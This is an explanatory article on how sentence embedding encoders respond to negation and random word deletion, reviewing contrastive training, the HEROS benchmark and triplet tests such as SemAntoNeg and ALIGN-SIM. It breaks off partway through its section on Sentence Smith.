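# How sentence embedding models respond to negation and random word deletion, and the benchmarks that test it

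## What sentence embeddings are and what the two tests ask of them

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence or short passage. The model that computes it is called an encoder. Embeddings are useful because computers can compare lists of numbers quickly. A search engine can embed millions of documents in advance, embed a query when it arrives, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Forums can find duplicate questions the same way, and many chatbots use embeddings to choose passages to read before they answer. These uses work only to the extent that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

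Researchers can test that by editing a sentence and measuring how far its embedding moves. Negation, usually done by inserting "not", changes the meaning a lot with little change to the wording. Random word deletion can change the meaning a little or a lot, depending on which words are removed. Many encoders place a sentence very close to its negation, and when words are deleted, the distance the embedding moves often doesn't match how much the meaning changed.

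### From words to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "I like playing the piano", where the input is one vector per word plus vectors for special tokens that mark the start and the end. A stack of transformer layers then recomputes all of these vectors. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the others, so a word's final vector depends on its surroundings. For example, "bank" should get different vectors in "river bank" and "bank account" (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same way, a "not" can, in principle, alter the vectors of all the words around it.

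At this point there is still one vector per token, and pooling combines them into a single vector. Mean pooling takes their average, while the main alternative keeps only the vector of the special token at the start. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) adapted the language model BERT to produce sentence embeddings. They tried both methods, as well as taking the largest value across tokens at each position in the vector, and made the mean their default.

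Averaging reduces the direct effect of adding a token. Suppose a sentence has $n$ tokens whose vectors average to $m$, and someone adds a token with vector $x$. If the other vectors stay the same, the new average is $m + (x - m)/(n+1)$. Adding a tenth token to a nine-token sentence therefore moves the average only a tenth of the way from $m$ to $x$. The transformer layers can have a much larger effect because they can change the other nine vectors too. But the pooling step gives "not" and "the" equal weight, so any extra weight for "not" has to come from training.

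### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. With $u = (1, 2, 2)$ and $v = (2, 1, 2)$, the top is $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$, both lengths are 3, and the cosine is $8/9$, or about 0.89. Doubling $v$ to $(4, 2, 4)$ doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. The vector $(2, -2, 1)$ is at right angles to $u$, so their cosine is 0. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of positions, but the calculation is the same.

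A cosine of 0.9 may not be high for a particular model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, points out that each model's scores fall within their own narrow range, so the same threshold can keep most pairs with one model and few with another. It is safer to compare two edits of the same sentence under the same encoder. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the encoder SONAR and a 44-word sentence announcing that grant money "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the negation scored closer to the original than the harmless rewording did.

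### Contrastive training

Pooling the output of a language model does not by itself give good embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych measured how well cosine similarities between embeddings agreed with human similarity ratings on seven test sets, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, and BERT's start-token vector scored 29.19. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61.32. After further training on sentence pairs, the BERT-based encoder scored 74.89.

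Most of the later encoders get this further training in contrastive form. The training data consist of positive pairs, two texts that should end up close together, and the encoder processes them in batches of $N$ pairs. For text $i$, with embedding $h_i$ and partner $h_i^+$, the loss that Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

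Training adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss, which is small when the text lies close to its own partner and far from the partners of the other texts in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. For example, suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the text has a cosine of 0.8 with its own partner and cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the partners of two other texts. The loss is then about 0.008, which leaves almost nothing to learn from this example. If one of the two lower cosines were 0.8 instead, the loss would rise to about 0.69.

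That jump matters for negation because a batch of random texts seldom contains the negation of one of its members, so an encoder can bring the loss close to zero by distinguishing topics, without representing "not". Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) describe the mismatch similarly in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*: the loss pushes apart texts with different content, but a statement and its negation have nearly the same content and opposite meanings.

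Positive pairs come from existing collections of matched texts, commonly questions with passages that answer them, duplicate forum questions, captions of the same photograph, and paraphrases produced by machine translation. Another source is natural language inference (NLI) data, in which each pair of sentences has one of three labels: entailment if the second sentence must be true whenever the first is, contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral if the first does not determine whether the second is true. For example, "The brown horse is near a red barrel at the rodeo" contradicts the same sentence with "far from" in place of "near". SNLI and MultiNLI, the two collections that Reimers and Gurevych used, hold about 570,000 and 430,000 pairs.

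In those two collections the annotators saw one sentence and wrote three more: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. So each entailment comes with a matching contradiction, and Gao and colleagues put the contradiction to work as a hard negative, a text that looks like the original but that training treats as different. Its embedding $h_j^-$ joins the bottom of the fraction:

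$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

Training now penalizes the model for keeping a contradiction's embedding close to that of the original sentence. Agreement with human ratings rose modestly, from 84.9 to 86.2, but these ratings are a poor measure of progress on negation.

### What human ratings measure

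Those ratings come from tests of semantic textual similarity (STS). *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known one, the STS Benchmark, which contains 8,628 pairs of English sentences from news, captions and forums. People rated each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning), with 3 meaning roughly equivalent but with some important information different or missing. An encoder's result is the correlation between its cosines and the ratings. This is now usually Spearman's correlation, which measures only how closely the two orderings of the pairs agree.

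One difficult pair in that paper describes a girl in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" and a girl in water with both. People rated the pair's similarity at 3.0. None of five leading systems came near that score. Four rated it between 4.0 and 4.8, and the fifth rated it 0.1.

Cer and colleagues distinguish similarity from relatedness. "Night" and "day", for example, are closely related but not very similar. Another standard test set, SICK, measures relatedness, and contradictory pairs score high on it. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, report 712 contradictory pairs in its training half. On a scale from 1 to 5, none scored below 2, and 653 scored 3 or more. SICK is one of the seven sets behind the averages that Reimers and Gurevych report, so an encoder that placed the sentences in every contradictory pair far apart would lose points on a standard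 measure of quality. Marelli and colleagues also observe that negation is infrequent in the other STS data, so an encoder can ignore it there and lose few points.

### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

Everything so far concerns bi-encoders, which embed each text separately and then compare the vectors. A cross-encoder processes both texts together and outputs a score without producing separate embeddings. It can compare the texts word by word and detect a "not" in one that is missing from the same place in the other. A bi-encoder computes each text's vector without access to the other text, so that one vector has to capture any detail that might matter in a later comparison.

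The cross-encoder is slow because it has to process every pair of sentences separately. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences means processing 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate takes about 65 hours on a single graphics processor. Their bi-encoder needed only 10,000 embeddings and about 5 seconds. It scored slightly lower on the STS Benchmark, with 85.35 against the cross-encoder's 88.33 for base-size models with the same training data. The gap was larger for arguments on topics absent from the training data, where the bi-encoder scored 50.65 and the cross-encoder 57.23.

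### Forms of negation, and shared words

English has many ways to express negation. The taxonomy of Petcu and colleagues separates operators, which attach to a word or clause and reverse it, from words that are negative in themselves, such as "refuse", "deny" and "lack". Operators include "not", "no" and "none", exclusions such as "besides", and affixes such as "un-", "dis-" and "-less". Antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" form a further group, because neither word is negative alone and they are opposed only when compared. The tests of sentence embeddings mostly use "not", negative prefixes and antonyms.

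All three leave most of the sentence alone, and lexical overlap puts a number on that. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the count of distinct words they share, divided by the count of all distinct words in either. "The old bridge is safe for heavy trucks" has eight distinct words. Here it is against five variants:

| Variant | Shared | All | Jaccard | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old bridge is not safe for heavy trucks | 8 | 9 | 0.89 | no |
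| The old bridge is unsafe for heavy trucks | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | no |
| The old bridge is dangerous for heavy trucks | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | no |
| Old bridge safe for heavy trucks | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | yes |
| Big lorries can cross the ageing span without risk | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | yes |

The three sentences that reverse the meaning share more words with the original than the two that keep it. (The last one keeps the meaning even though it contains a negative word, "without".) This example is invented, but Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found much the same in sentences written for an audit of similarity checks. Natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful full rewrites about 0.06. Frias attributes the gap to how people write, since negating a sentence adds or swaps a word, while agreeing in fresh words replaces nearly all of them. An encoder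 that only counted shared words would therefore rate the reversals as closer to the original than the rewrites.

### One edit from two sides

Deleting "not" from the first sentence in the table gives back the original. Adding "not" and deleting it therefore compare the same two sentences, and since $\cos(u,v) = \cos(v,u)$, their similarity is the same in both cases. If adding "not" barely changes an encoder's output, deleting it will barely change the output either, and a deletion test that counts stability as success would score this insensitivity to negation as robustness.

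Most small words can be removed without changing what a sentence means. *SIFTER* (2023) builds training pairs on the premise that a sentence keeps its meaning without its articles and most of its conjunctions, which is reasonable for "the" but riskier for "or". How much an embedding should change therefore depends on which word is deleted. A good encoder's embedding should barely change when "the" or "is" is removed, but should change when "not" is, even though all three are short, common words.

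*ANALOGICAL* (Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2023) includes both edits in one benchmark, with 100,000 sentence pairs for each. In the deletion pairs, one sentence has lost 20% of its words at random, and the two sentences should lie close together. In the negation pairs, one sentence has lost its negation marker, and the two should lie far apart. Across eight language models, the negation pairs were on average never more than 0.05 farther apart than the deletion pairs, on a scale where each model's closest dataset gets 0 and its farthest gets 1. With BERT, the average distance was 0.36 for deletion pairs and 0.37 for negation pairs; with SpanBERT, it was 0.23 for both. With T5, the negation pairs were much closer than the deletion pairs, at 0.00 against 0.22.

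The comparison is rough because the two sets of pairs come from different collections of sentences, and because the models were general language models with the start-token vector used as the embedding, which worked so badly for Reimers and Gurevych. The labels can also conflict. If a ten-word sentence contains one "not", deleting two words at random removes the "not" one time in five. The deletion set still labels the resulting pair as belonging close together, while the negation set would label the same pair as belonging far apart.

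Gao and colleagues trained a model on positive pairs made of a sentence and a copy with one word randomly deleted. Agreement with human ratings was 75.9, compared with 82.5 when both members of the pair were the full sentence and only random noise inside the network made their embeddings differ. Deleting 30% of the words lowered agreement to 68.2. Lost meaning may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the model trained with one-word deletions also spread its embeddings less evenly over the space.

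### How far apart a sentence and its negation should be

Whether an encoder should place contradictory texts far apart depends on the task. In search, a document that contradicts the query is usually on topic and often what the user needs. SciFact, which tests search over scientific abstracts, counts an abstract as relevant whether it supports or refutes the claim in the query (*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, 2026). In ArguAna, a task in the search benchmark *BEIR* (2021), the query is an argument and the correct result is the best counterargument, so an encoder that placed opposing texts far apart would fail.

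Other programs have to detect whether two texts mean the same thing. BEIR also includes duplicate-question retrieval, where a question with the opposite meaning is a wrong answer. Frias lists further cases: caches that reuse an old answer when a new question looks equivalent, filters that drop redundant documents, and "drift guards" that check whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. One such guard compared "withhold the study drug", an instruction for patients with chest tightness, with "administer the study drug". The guard raises an alarm only when the cosine falls below 0.60. The cosine here was 0.9608, so the change went through.

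Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, write the second requirement as an inequality. For a sentence $q$, a paraphrase $q^+$ and a near-copy with a different meaning $q^-$,

$$\cos(q, q^+) \ge \cos(q, q^-) + \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a safety margin. Ordinary topical search needs only that both of them rank above unrelated texts. On paper one encoder could satisfy both, with paraphrases nearest, negations at a middle distance and unrelated sentences far off. *SDA* (2022) aims for roughly this arrangement: its training treats the negated sentence as a negative example but relaxes the push, on the grounds that a negation has more to do with the original than a random sentence does.

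Ralev and colleagues doubt that a single vector can work well both for search and for detecting changes in meaning. When they added near-copies with changed meanings to the training data, search quality on unfamiliar collections fell by 8 to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. They held training time constant, so some of that loss may come from less training on ordinary search pairs. They suggest using cosine similarity to fetch candidates and a second model, which compares the texts token by token, to decide whether any candidate means the same as the query.

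## HEROS: six small edits compared across sixty encoders

The cosine between a sentence and its negation is easier to interpret next to the cosines for other edits of the same sentence. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) made six different edits to each of 1,000 sentences to build the HEROS dataset. They then compared how far each kind of edit moved the embeddings of 60 encoders in common use at the time. The encoders differed in size and design, but their training data explained most of the differences in how they responded.

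### Making the pairs

The sentences come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. Chiang and colleagues kept grammatical sentences of 9 to 24 words without swearing. They left out questions, because a question and its negation ask the same thing. In each sentence they picked one verb or adjective that was important to the meaning and had both a synonym and an antonym. Here is one of their sentences with all six edits, where the chosen word is "illegal":

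| Edit | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None (original) | And that is why it is (or was) illegal. |
| Synonym | And that is why it is (or was) illegitimate. |
| Antonym | And that is why it is (or was) legal. |
| Random word | And that is why it is (or was) here. |
| Typo | And that is why it is (or was) illiegal. |
| Main-verb negation | And that is not why it is (or was) illegal. |
| Antonym-place negation | And that is why it is (or was) not illegal. |

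The authors spent 72 hours choosing the synonyms and antonyms themselves, using four online dictionaries. For the random word, they hid the word to be replaced, used BERT to suggest others, and discarded any that were synonyms, antonyms or close in meaning. The typos come from Wikipedia's lists of common misspellings or, when the word wasn't listed, from changing a letter or two.

Main-verb negation adds "not" to the main verb, while antonym-place negation adds it to the word that the antonym edit replaces. If the verb or adjective already had a "not", the authors removed it instead. Sometimes the antonym edit replaces the main verb, so the two negations are identical. In a sample on the dataset's Hugging Face page, "I appreciate it" becomes "I do not appreciate it" under both.

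Some of the edits change the meaning less than their labels suggest. "That is not why it is illegal" still implies that it is illegal, and denies only the explanation. Removing the "not" from "You do not know how much that boosted my self-esteem right now" leaves the speaker just as grateful. BERT's random replacement for "boosted" in that sentence was "affects", which is fairly close in meaning. With 1,000 sentences per edit, the averages are still informative, but they probably understate how much a clear reversal of meaning would change a sentence's embedding.

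All six edits keep most of the wording. Turning one sentence of a HEROS pair into the other changes about 10% of the tokens on average, compared with 54% in the STS Benchmark. However, some edits keep more of the wording than others. Adding "not" keeps every original word, while a synonym replaces one, which biases any encoder that responds to shared words towards rating the negated sentence as closer to the original.

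### Why there is no correct score

Unlike the STS tests, HEROS has no human ratings. Chiang and colleagues give two reasons: a particular similarity score is hard to justify, and how close a sentence should be to its negation depends on the task.

So an encoder can't pass or fail HEROS. The paper suggests comparing the encoder's average similarity for each of the six edits to see what kind of similarity it measures. For example, an encoder that scores negations higher than synonyms is a poor choice for finding paraphrases.

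### Correcting for the average cosine

Comparing raw cosines across encoders would be misleading because each encoder's cosines fall within their own range. A cosine of 0.90 between a sentence and its negation means little if the encoder already gives two random sentences 0.80.

Chiang and colleagues estimated this baseline separately for each encoder. They split the original sentences into two halves of 500, paired every sentence in one half with every sentence in the other, and averaged the 250,000 cosines. If $c$ is the cosine of an edited pair and $b$ is this average, the normalised cosine is

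$$\frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

A value of 1 means the edit did not change the embedding's direction, and 0 means the edited sentence is no closer to the original than a random sentence would be. A raw cosine of 0.90 becomes 0.50 with a baseline of 0.80, and 0.89 with a baseline of 0.10.

For any one encoder, the formula subtracts the same number from every cosine and divides by the same number, so it can't change which of two edits is closer. The choice of baseline matters only when comparing scores between encoders. The baseline also depends on the texts. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) used one of the HEROS encoders, *paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2*, on written explanations of whether a drug had caused a reaction. Explanations that answered unrelated questions still had cosines of about 0.30 to 0.40. Those texts share a subject and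 vocabulary, which random Reddit comments mostly don't, so a baseline from one collection may not suit another.

All the HEROS scores below are normalised cosines.

### The same model with different training data

The clearest comparison in HEROS is between encoders built from MPNet, a language model about the size of the standard BERT, and trained on different collections of text pairs. The table gives the average score for each edit. The last row, an average of GloVe vectors, shows what happens when "not" can't affect the vectors of the words around it.

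| Encoder and training pairs | Synonym | Antonym | Main-verb negation | Antonym-place negation | Random word | Typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, questions and answers | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.838 | 0.879 |
| MPNet, paraphrases and NLI | 0.934 | 0.727 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.809 | 0.848 |
| MPNet, 1.17 billion mixed pairs | 0.923 | 0.831 | 0.897 | 0.917 | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.833 | 0.842 |

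When the encoder was trained on questions and answers, negation moved the embedding less than any other edit did. When it was trained on paraphrases and NLI data, main-verb negation moved the embedding the most. The synonym scores are identical in these two rows, so training on paraphrases and NLI data did not make the encoder more sensitive to every change.

The antonym and antonym-place columns compare two edits that mean nearly the same thing, such as "legal" and "not illegal". With question-answer training, the antonym scored 0.870 and the explicit negation 0.955, so the encoder responded much more to the swapped word than to the "not". With paraphrase and NLI training, the scores were 0.727 and 0.741, so the two edits had almost the same effect. This similarity is better evidence that the encoder represents the reversal in meaning than a low negation score alone.

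#### Question-answer data

Seven of the encoders were trained only on question-answer data and similar pairs of posts and replies. Their scores for main-verb negation ranged from 0.910 to 0.973, each higher than the same encoder's synonym score. Chiang and colleagues' explanation is that a negated answer often still answers the question. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" both answer "Is the bridge safe?", so contrastive training on such question-answer pairs does not teach the encoder to separate the two answers.

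Model size made little difference here. Four of the seven are versions of GTR, a search encoder built on Google's T5 language model. The negation score fell only from 0.940 for the smallest version, with 110 million parameters, to 0.910 for the largest, with 4.8 billion.

#### Paraphrase and NLI data

Nine encoders were trained on paraphrase collections that include NLI data. For eight of them, main-verb negation scored between 0.689 and 0.812, always below the random-word edit. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the NLI data, where a negated sentence usually counts as a contradiction and so serves as a hard negative.

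The paraphrase collections also contain many other kinds of data, so the results from these nine encoders aren't enough to identify the cause. *Paraphrase Data*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers library that provides the encoders, lists twelve training sets for one of them, including simplified Wikipedia sentences, image captions and duplicate questions. Sentence-T5, another family built on T5, learned from question-answer pairs and the SNLI part of the NLI data. It reacted to negation more strongly than almost any other encoder in HEROS, with scores falling from 0.741 for the smallest version to 0.662 for the largest. GTR is also built on T5 and learned from question-answer pairs, so the NLI data is the most likely reason the two families react differently to negation.

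The ninth paraphrase encoder, a three-layer version of the small language model MiniLM, scored 0.901 for negation and 0.894 for synonyms. Chiang and colleagues suggest that it has too few parameters and too short an embedding to do better, but the other encoders don't fit that explanation well. The paraphrase-trained versions of MiniLM with 6 and 12 layers scored 0.812 and 0.771 with embeddings of the same length, 384 numbers. Two other encoders in the group scored 0.745 and 0.689 with fewer parameters than the three-layer model. The number of layers seems a better explanation, since "not" can alter the vectors of the words around it at each layer.

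#### Mixed data

The ten encoders in the last supervised group were trained on 32 datasets with 1.17 billion pairs, including the same NLI data, according to Chiang and colleagues. Surprisingly, main-verb negation still scored between 0.884 and 0.958. It scored higher than a synonym for five of the ten encoders, and antonym-place negation did for eight. Chiang and colleagues point out that a search with such an encoder would be more likely to return the negation of a sentence than a version with one word replaced by a synonym.

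They attribute this to dilution, since NLI data made up only 0.24% of the pairs. The true share was probably a tenth of that. Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2*, the model card for the mixed-data MPNet encoder in the table, lists 277,230 NLI pairs out of 1,170,060,424, or 0.024%.

But training can draw from a dataset more or less often than its share of the pairs suggests. The previous version of the same encoder, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v1*, includes the settings that determined how often training drew from each dataset. Reddit comments made up 65% of the pairs but only about 19% of the draws, while NLI data accounted for about 1.2% of the draws. Over 920,000 training steps of 512 pairs each, that comes to nearly 6 million NLI examples, or about 21 passes through the whole NLI collection. This encoder still scored 0.914 for main-verb negation.

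So the encoder had plenty of opportunity to learn from NLI data, and the dilution argument needs a small change. The proportion of NLI examples in the training data seems to have mattered, rather than the number the encoder processed. Most of the other 99% of draws did not train the encoder to separate a sentence from its negation, and they updated the same parameters.

The six-layer MiniLM shows the same pattern as MPNet. Its negation score was 0.973 with question-answer data, 0.812 with paraphrase and NLI data, and 0.958 and 0.955 in two versions with mixed data.

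### Encoders trained without labelled pairs

The other half of HEROS covers unsupervised encoders, which learn from single sentences, and versions of them trained further on NLI data. Unsupervised SimCSE, for instance, pairs each sentence with itself, so nothing in its training concerns negation.

Sixteen of the encoders were trained without labelled pairs or artificially negated sentences. Their scores for main-verb negation ranged from 0.887 to 0.949, and in twelve of them negation scored higher than the synonym edit. The SNCSE method adds rule-generated negated sentences to otherwise unsupervised training. Its four encoders had uneven scores, from 0.795 to 0.944. Chiang and colleagues suspect that SNCSE's rules mishandle contractions such as "don't".

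Further training on NLI data had a large and consistent effect. HEROS contains eight encoders both before and after it:

- Main-verb negation fell by between 0.10 and 0.23 in all eight.
- Synonyms rose in all eight.
- Random words changed by about 0.04 at most, in either direction.

With the BERT-based SimCSE encoder, negation fell from 0.915 to 0.778, while synonyms rose from 0.906 to 0.940 and random words from 0.832 to 0.839. This is the strongest evidence in HEROS that NLI data causes the sensitivity to negation, because each comparison keeps the language model and the method the same. It also counts against the idea that a single vector is too small to encode negation, since the vectors had the same number of dimensions before and after.

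### Where the "not" goes

For 56 of the 60 encoders, negating the main verb moved the embedding further than negating the word that had an antonym. The other four, three with the opposite result and one tie, are all unsupervised encoders built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Chiang and colleagues conclude that encoders can capture how high a verb stands in the grammatical structure of a sentence and give more weight to a negation of the main verb.

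The GloVe row casts doubt on that. Averaged word vectors contain no information about grammar or word order, yet they show the same pattern, with 0.988 for main-verb negation and 0.992 for the other. The gap is tiny because negation hardly changes these vectors, but negating the main verb still moved the average about 50% further. A simpler explanation is that negating a verb often adds "do" or "did" as well as "not", while negating an adjective adds only "not". Grammar may still contribute to the larger gaps in the transformer encoders. Testing that would require comparing negations that add the same words in different places.

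### Equal STS averages, different behaviour

The usual measure of quality, the average score on the standard STS tests, would not reveal any of these differences. Chiang and colleagues compared two encoders with nearly the same average. A large RoBERTa with 355 million parameters, trained on the mixed data, averages 81.07. DistilRoBERTa, with 82 million parameters and trained on the paraphrase and NLI data, averages 81.12.

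| Edit | Large RoBERTa, mixed data | DistilRoBERTa, paraphrases and NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.928 | 0.926 |
| Random word | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Typo | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| Antonym | 0.834 | 0.742 |
| Main-verb negation | 0.884 | 0.734 |
| Antonym-place negation | 0.909 | 0.779 |

The large RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa gave nearly the same results for synonyms and random words, and similar results for typos, but they differed on the three edits that reverse the meaning. Main-verb negation was a milder change than a typo for the large RoBERTa, but the most drastic of the six edits for DistilRoBERTa.

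A second pair differs even more. An SNCSE encoder with an STS average of 81.77 scored 0.944 for main-verb negation, while the MPNet encoder trained on paraphrases and NLI data, with an average of 81.57, scored 0.707. Someone who used STS averages to choose an encoder for filtering out duplicate questions could therefore easily pick one that treats opposite questions as duplicates.

### Is insensitivity to negation a defect?

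*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) says that text encoders still do not capture negation properly, and proposes retraining them. Another view is that the encoders learned what their training pairs rewarded. If a question's correct match can be either "yes, it is" or "no, it isn't", an encoder that places the two answers close together is behaving as it was trained to.

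Most of the HEROS results support the second view. The same language model becomes sensitive or insensitive to negation depending on its training pairs, and a few hundred thousand NLI examples are enough to change its sensitivity unless other data outweighs them. The encoders that react strongly to negation have also learned a bias in training that suits contradiction detection better than search. For nearly all of them, replacing "illegal" with "legal" moves the embedding further than replacing it with an unrelated word, as one would expect from training that uses contradictions as hard negatives.

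Typos are harder to explain in this way. All seven question-answer encoders placed a misspelt sentence farther from the original than its negation, although a typo leaves the intended meaning unchanged and no ordinary use of embeddings calls for that ordering. A misspelling often breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while "not" leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so these encoders are at least partly measuring wording. Larger models handled typos better. From the smallest to the largest GTR, the typo score rose from 0.839 to 0.900, almost level with synonyms at 0.903.

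The mixed-data encoders are also hard to defend, because people use them for many tasks. The model card for the earlier MPNet version recommends it for search, clustering and sentence similarity. Insensitivity to negation does little harm in topical search, but it is a defect in a program that checks whether two sentences mean the same thing, even though the training data fully explains it.

### Newer encoders

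No one appears to have published HEROS results for encoders released after 2023, so its scores describe an earlier generation. Other tests suggest that at least some newer encoders do better. *ALEE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that explicit negation was the easiest to detect of its four kinds of edit. Frias found that the strongest encoders in his audit could usually distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both overlapped equally with the original's wording.

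HEROS also reports only averages over the 1,000 sentences. If negations average 0.947 and synonyms 0.934, the negation might be closer than the synonym for nearly every sentence or for little more than half. A user would have to compare the two edits sentence by sentence to find out how often an encoder would pick the wrong sentence.

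## Triplet tests, from the first in 2018 to ALEE in 2026

Triplet tests count how often an encoder prefers the wrong sentence, which the HEROS averages don't show. Each item has three texts: an original $s$, a text $p$ with the same meaning, and a foil $f$, which looks like the original but means something else. The encoder gets the item right if the original is closer to $p$ than to $f$. Over a set $T$ of such items, triplet accuracy is

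$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,p,f)\in T}\mathbb{1}\left[\cos(s,p) > \cos(s,f)\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%.

Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) introduced the first triplet test for negation in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*. In their example, the original sentence is "A rabbit is jumping over the fence", the same-meaning text replaces "jumping" with "hopping", and the foil is "A rabbit is not jumping over the fence". Across the test, averaged GloVe vectors gave a mean cosine with the original of 0.974 for synonym versions and 0.988 for negations. A triplet with these scores counts as an error because the foil is closer to the original. InferSent, an early encoder trained on NLI data, had means of 0.947 and 0.886, which would count as correct.

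Both cosines come from the same encoder and the same original, so the comparison needs no correction for the encoder's average cosine. But a margin of 0.001 counts as much as a margin of 0.3. The result also depends on how much the same-meaning text differs from the original, which varies widely between tests.

### English tests from 2018 to 2024

Zhu and colleagues made 674 negation triplets from image captions and news sentences. A program replaced the verb with a synonym or inserted "not", and people checked the results. The methods they compared predate today's encoders:

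| Method | Cosine with synonym version | Cosine with negation | Triplet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Means (several kinds of word-vector averages, joined together) | 0.985 | 0.995 | 6.8% |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.974 | 0.988 | 13.1% |
| Sent2Vec (averages of words and short phrases) | 0.913 | 0.935 | 42.0% |
| SkipThought (trained to predict neighbouring sentences) | 0.883 | 0.820 | 78.2% |
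| InferSent (trained on NLI data) | 0.947 | 0.886 | 91.1% |

InferSent's lead fits the later HEROS results, where training on NLI data made encoders more sensitive to negation. But InferSent's accuracy fell to 18.5% in another of the five tests, which also used a negated sentence as the foil. In that test, the text that should have been closer to the original was a clause taken from it, such as "The purchase was expected" from "Octel said the purchase was expected". This standard is debatable, because reporting a statement is not the same as making it. Still, the drop shows how much triplet accuracy depends on which text is compared with the foil.

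*It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced a harder test, SemAntoNeg. It has 3,152 items with three options each, so guessing gives 33.3%. For "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The last is correct because it combines an antonym with a negation. An encoder that relies on shared words will choose the option that only adds "not", and score far below chance.

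Vahtola and colleagues tested 114 encoders. The most downloaded, a six-layer MiniLM trained on mixed data, scored 1.9%. The mixed-data MPNet encoder from HEROS scored 31.9%, while the encoders trained specifically on NLI data scored between 66.6% and 93.6%. Paraphrase-trained versions of MiniLM with 12, 6 and 3 layers scored 55.9%, 43.3% and 0.03% (one correct answer out of 3,152). The three-layer version is the paraphrase encoder that barely reacted to negation in HEROS, and its score here supports the explanation that it has too few layers.

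Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. The twelve best encoders all failed on the same 105 items, 70 of which are based on treating "possible" and "actual" as opposites. The benchmark also labels "That is not bad" as a paraphrase of "That is good", although many speakers use the first as fainter praise.

Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *ALIGN-SIM*, put negation among a wider set of expectations. They proposed five criteria:

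- A sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than two random sentences are to each other.
- Replacing a few words with synonyms should leave the embedding nearly unchanged.
- A paraphrase should be closer to the original than a copy with one word replaced by its antonym.
- A negated sentence should be close to a paraphrase that expresses the same thing without negation.
- A paraphrase should be closer to the original than a copy with some of its words swapped around.

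None of the 13 encoders met all five criteria. Five were dedicated sentence encoders, and the other eight took embeddings from large language models, most of which had not been trained to produce them. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, the copy with the antonym was usually closer to the original question than the paraphrase was. Only LLaMA 2 did somewhat better. Yet most of the 13 had done well on SentEval, a popular set of classification tasks for embeddings.

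The criterion about negated sentences has no foil, so it instead tests whether the word "not" makes an encoder separate two sentences that mean the same. Sentence-BERT scored highest (0.757) and the language model Bloom lowest (0.006). These scores are hard to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues multiplied each average cosine by one minus the encoder's average cosine for random pairs. An encoder that gives random pairs an average cosine of 0.5 can therefore score at most 0.5, even on identical sentences. Bloom's low score mainly shows that it gives nearly all sentence pairs a cosine close to 1.

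### Sentence Smith: foils from edited meaning graphs

Inserting "not" by rule gives little variety, and asking a language model to write foils gives little control over what changes. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, edited a representation of the sentence's meaning and then turned it back into text. The procedure has four steps:

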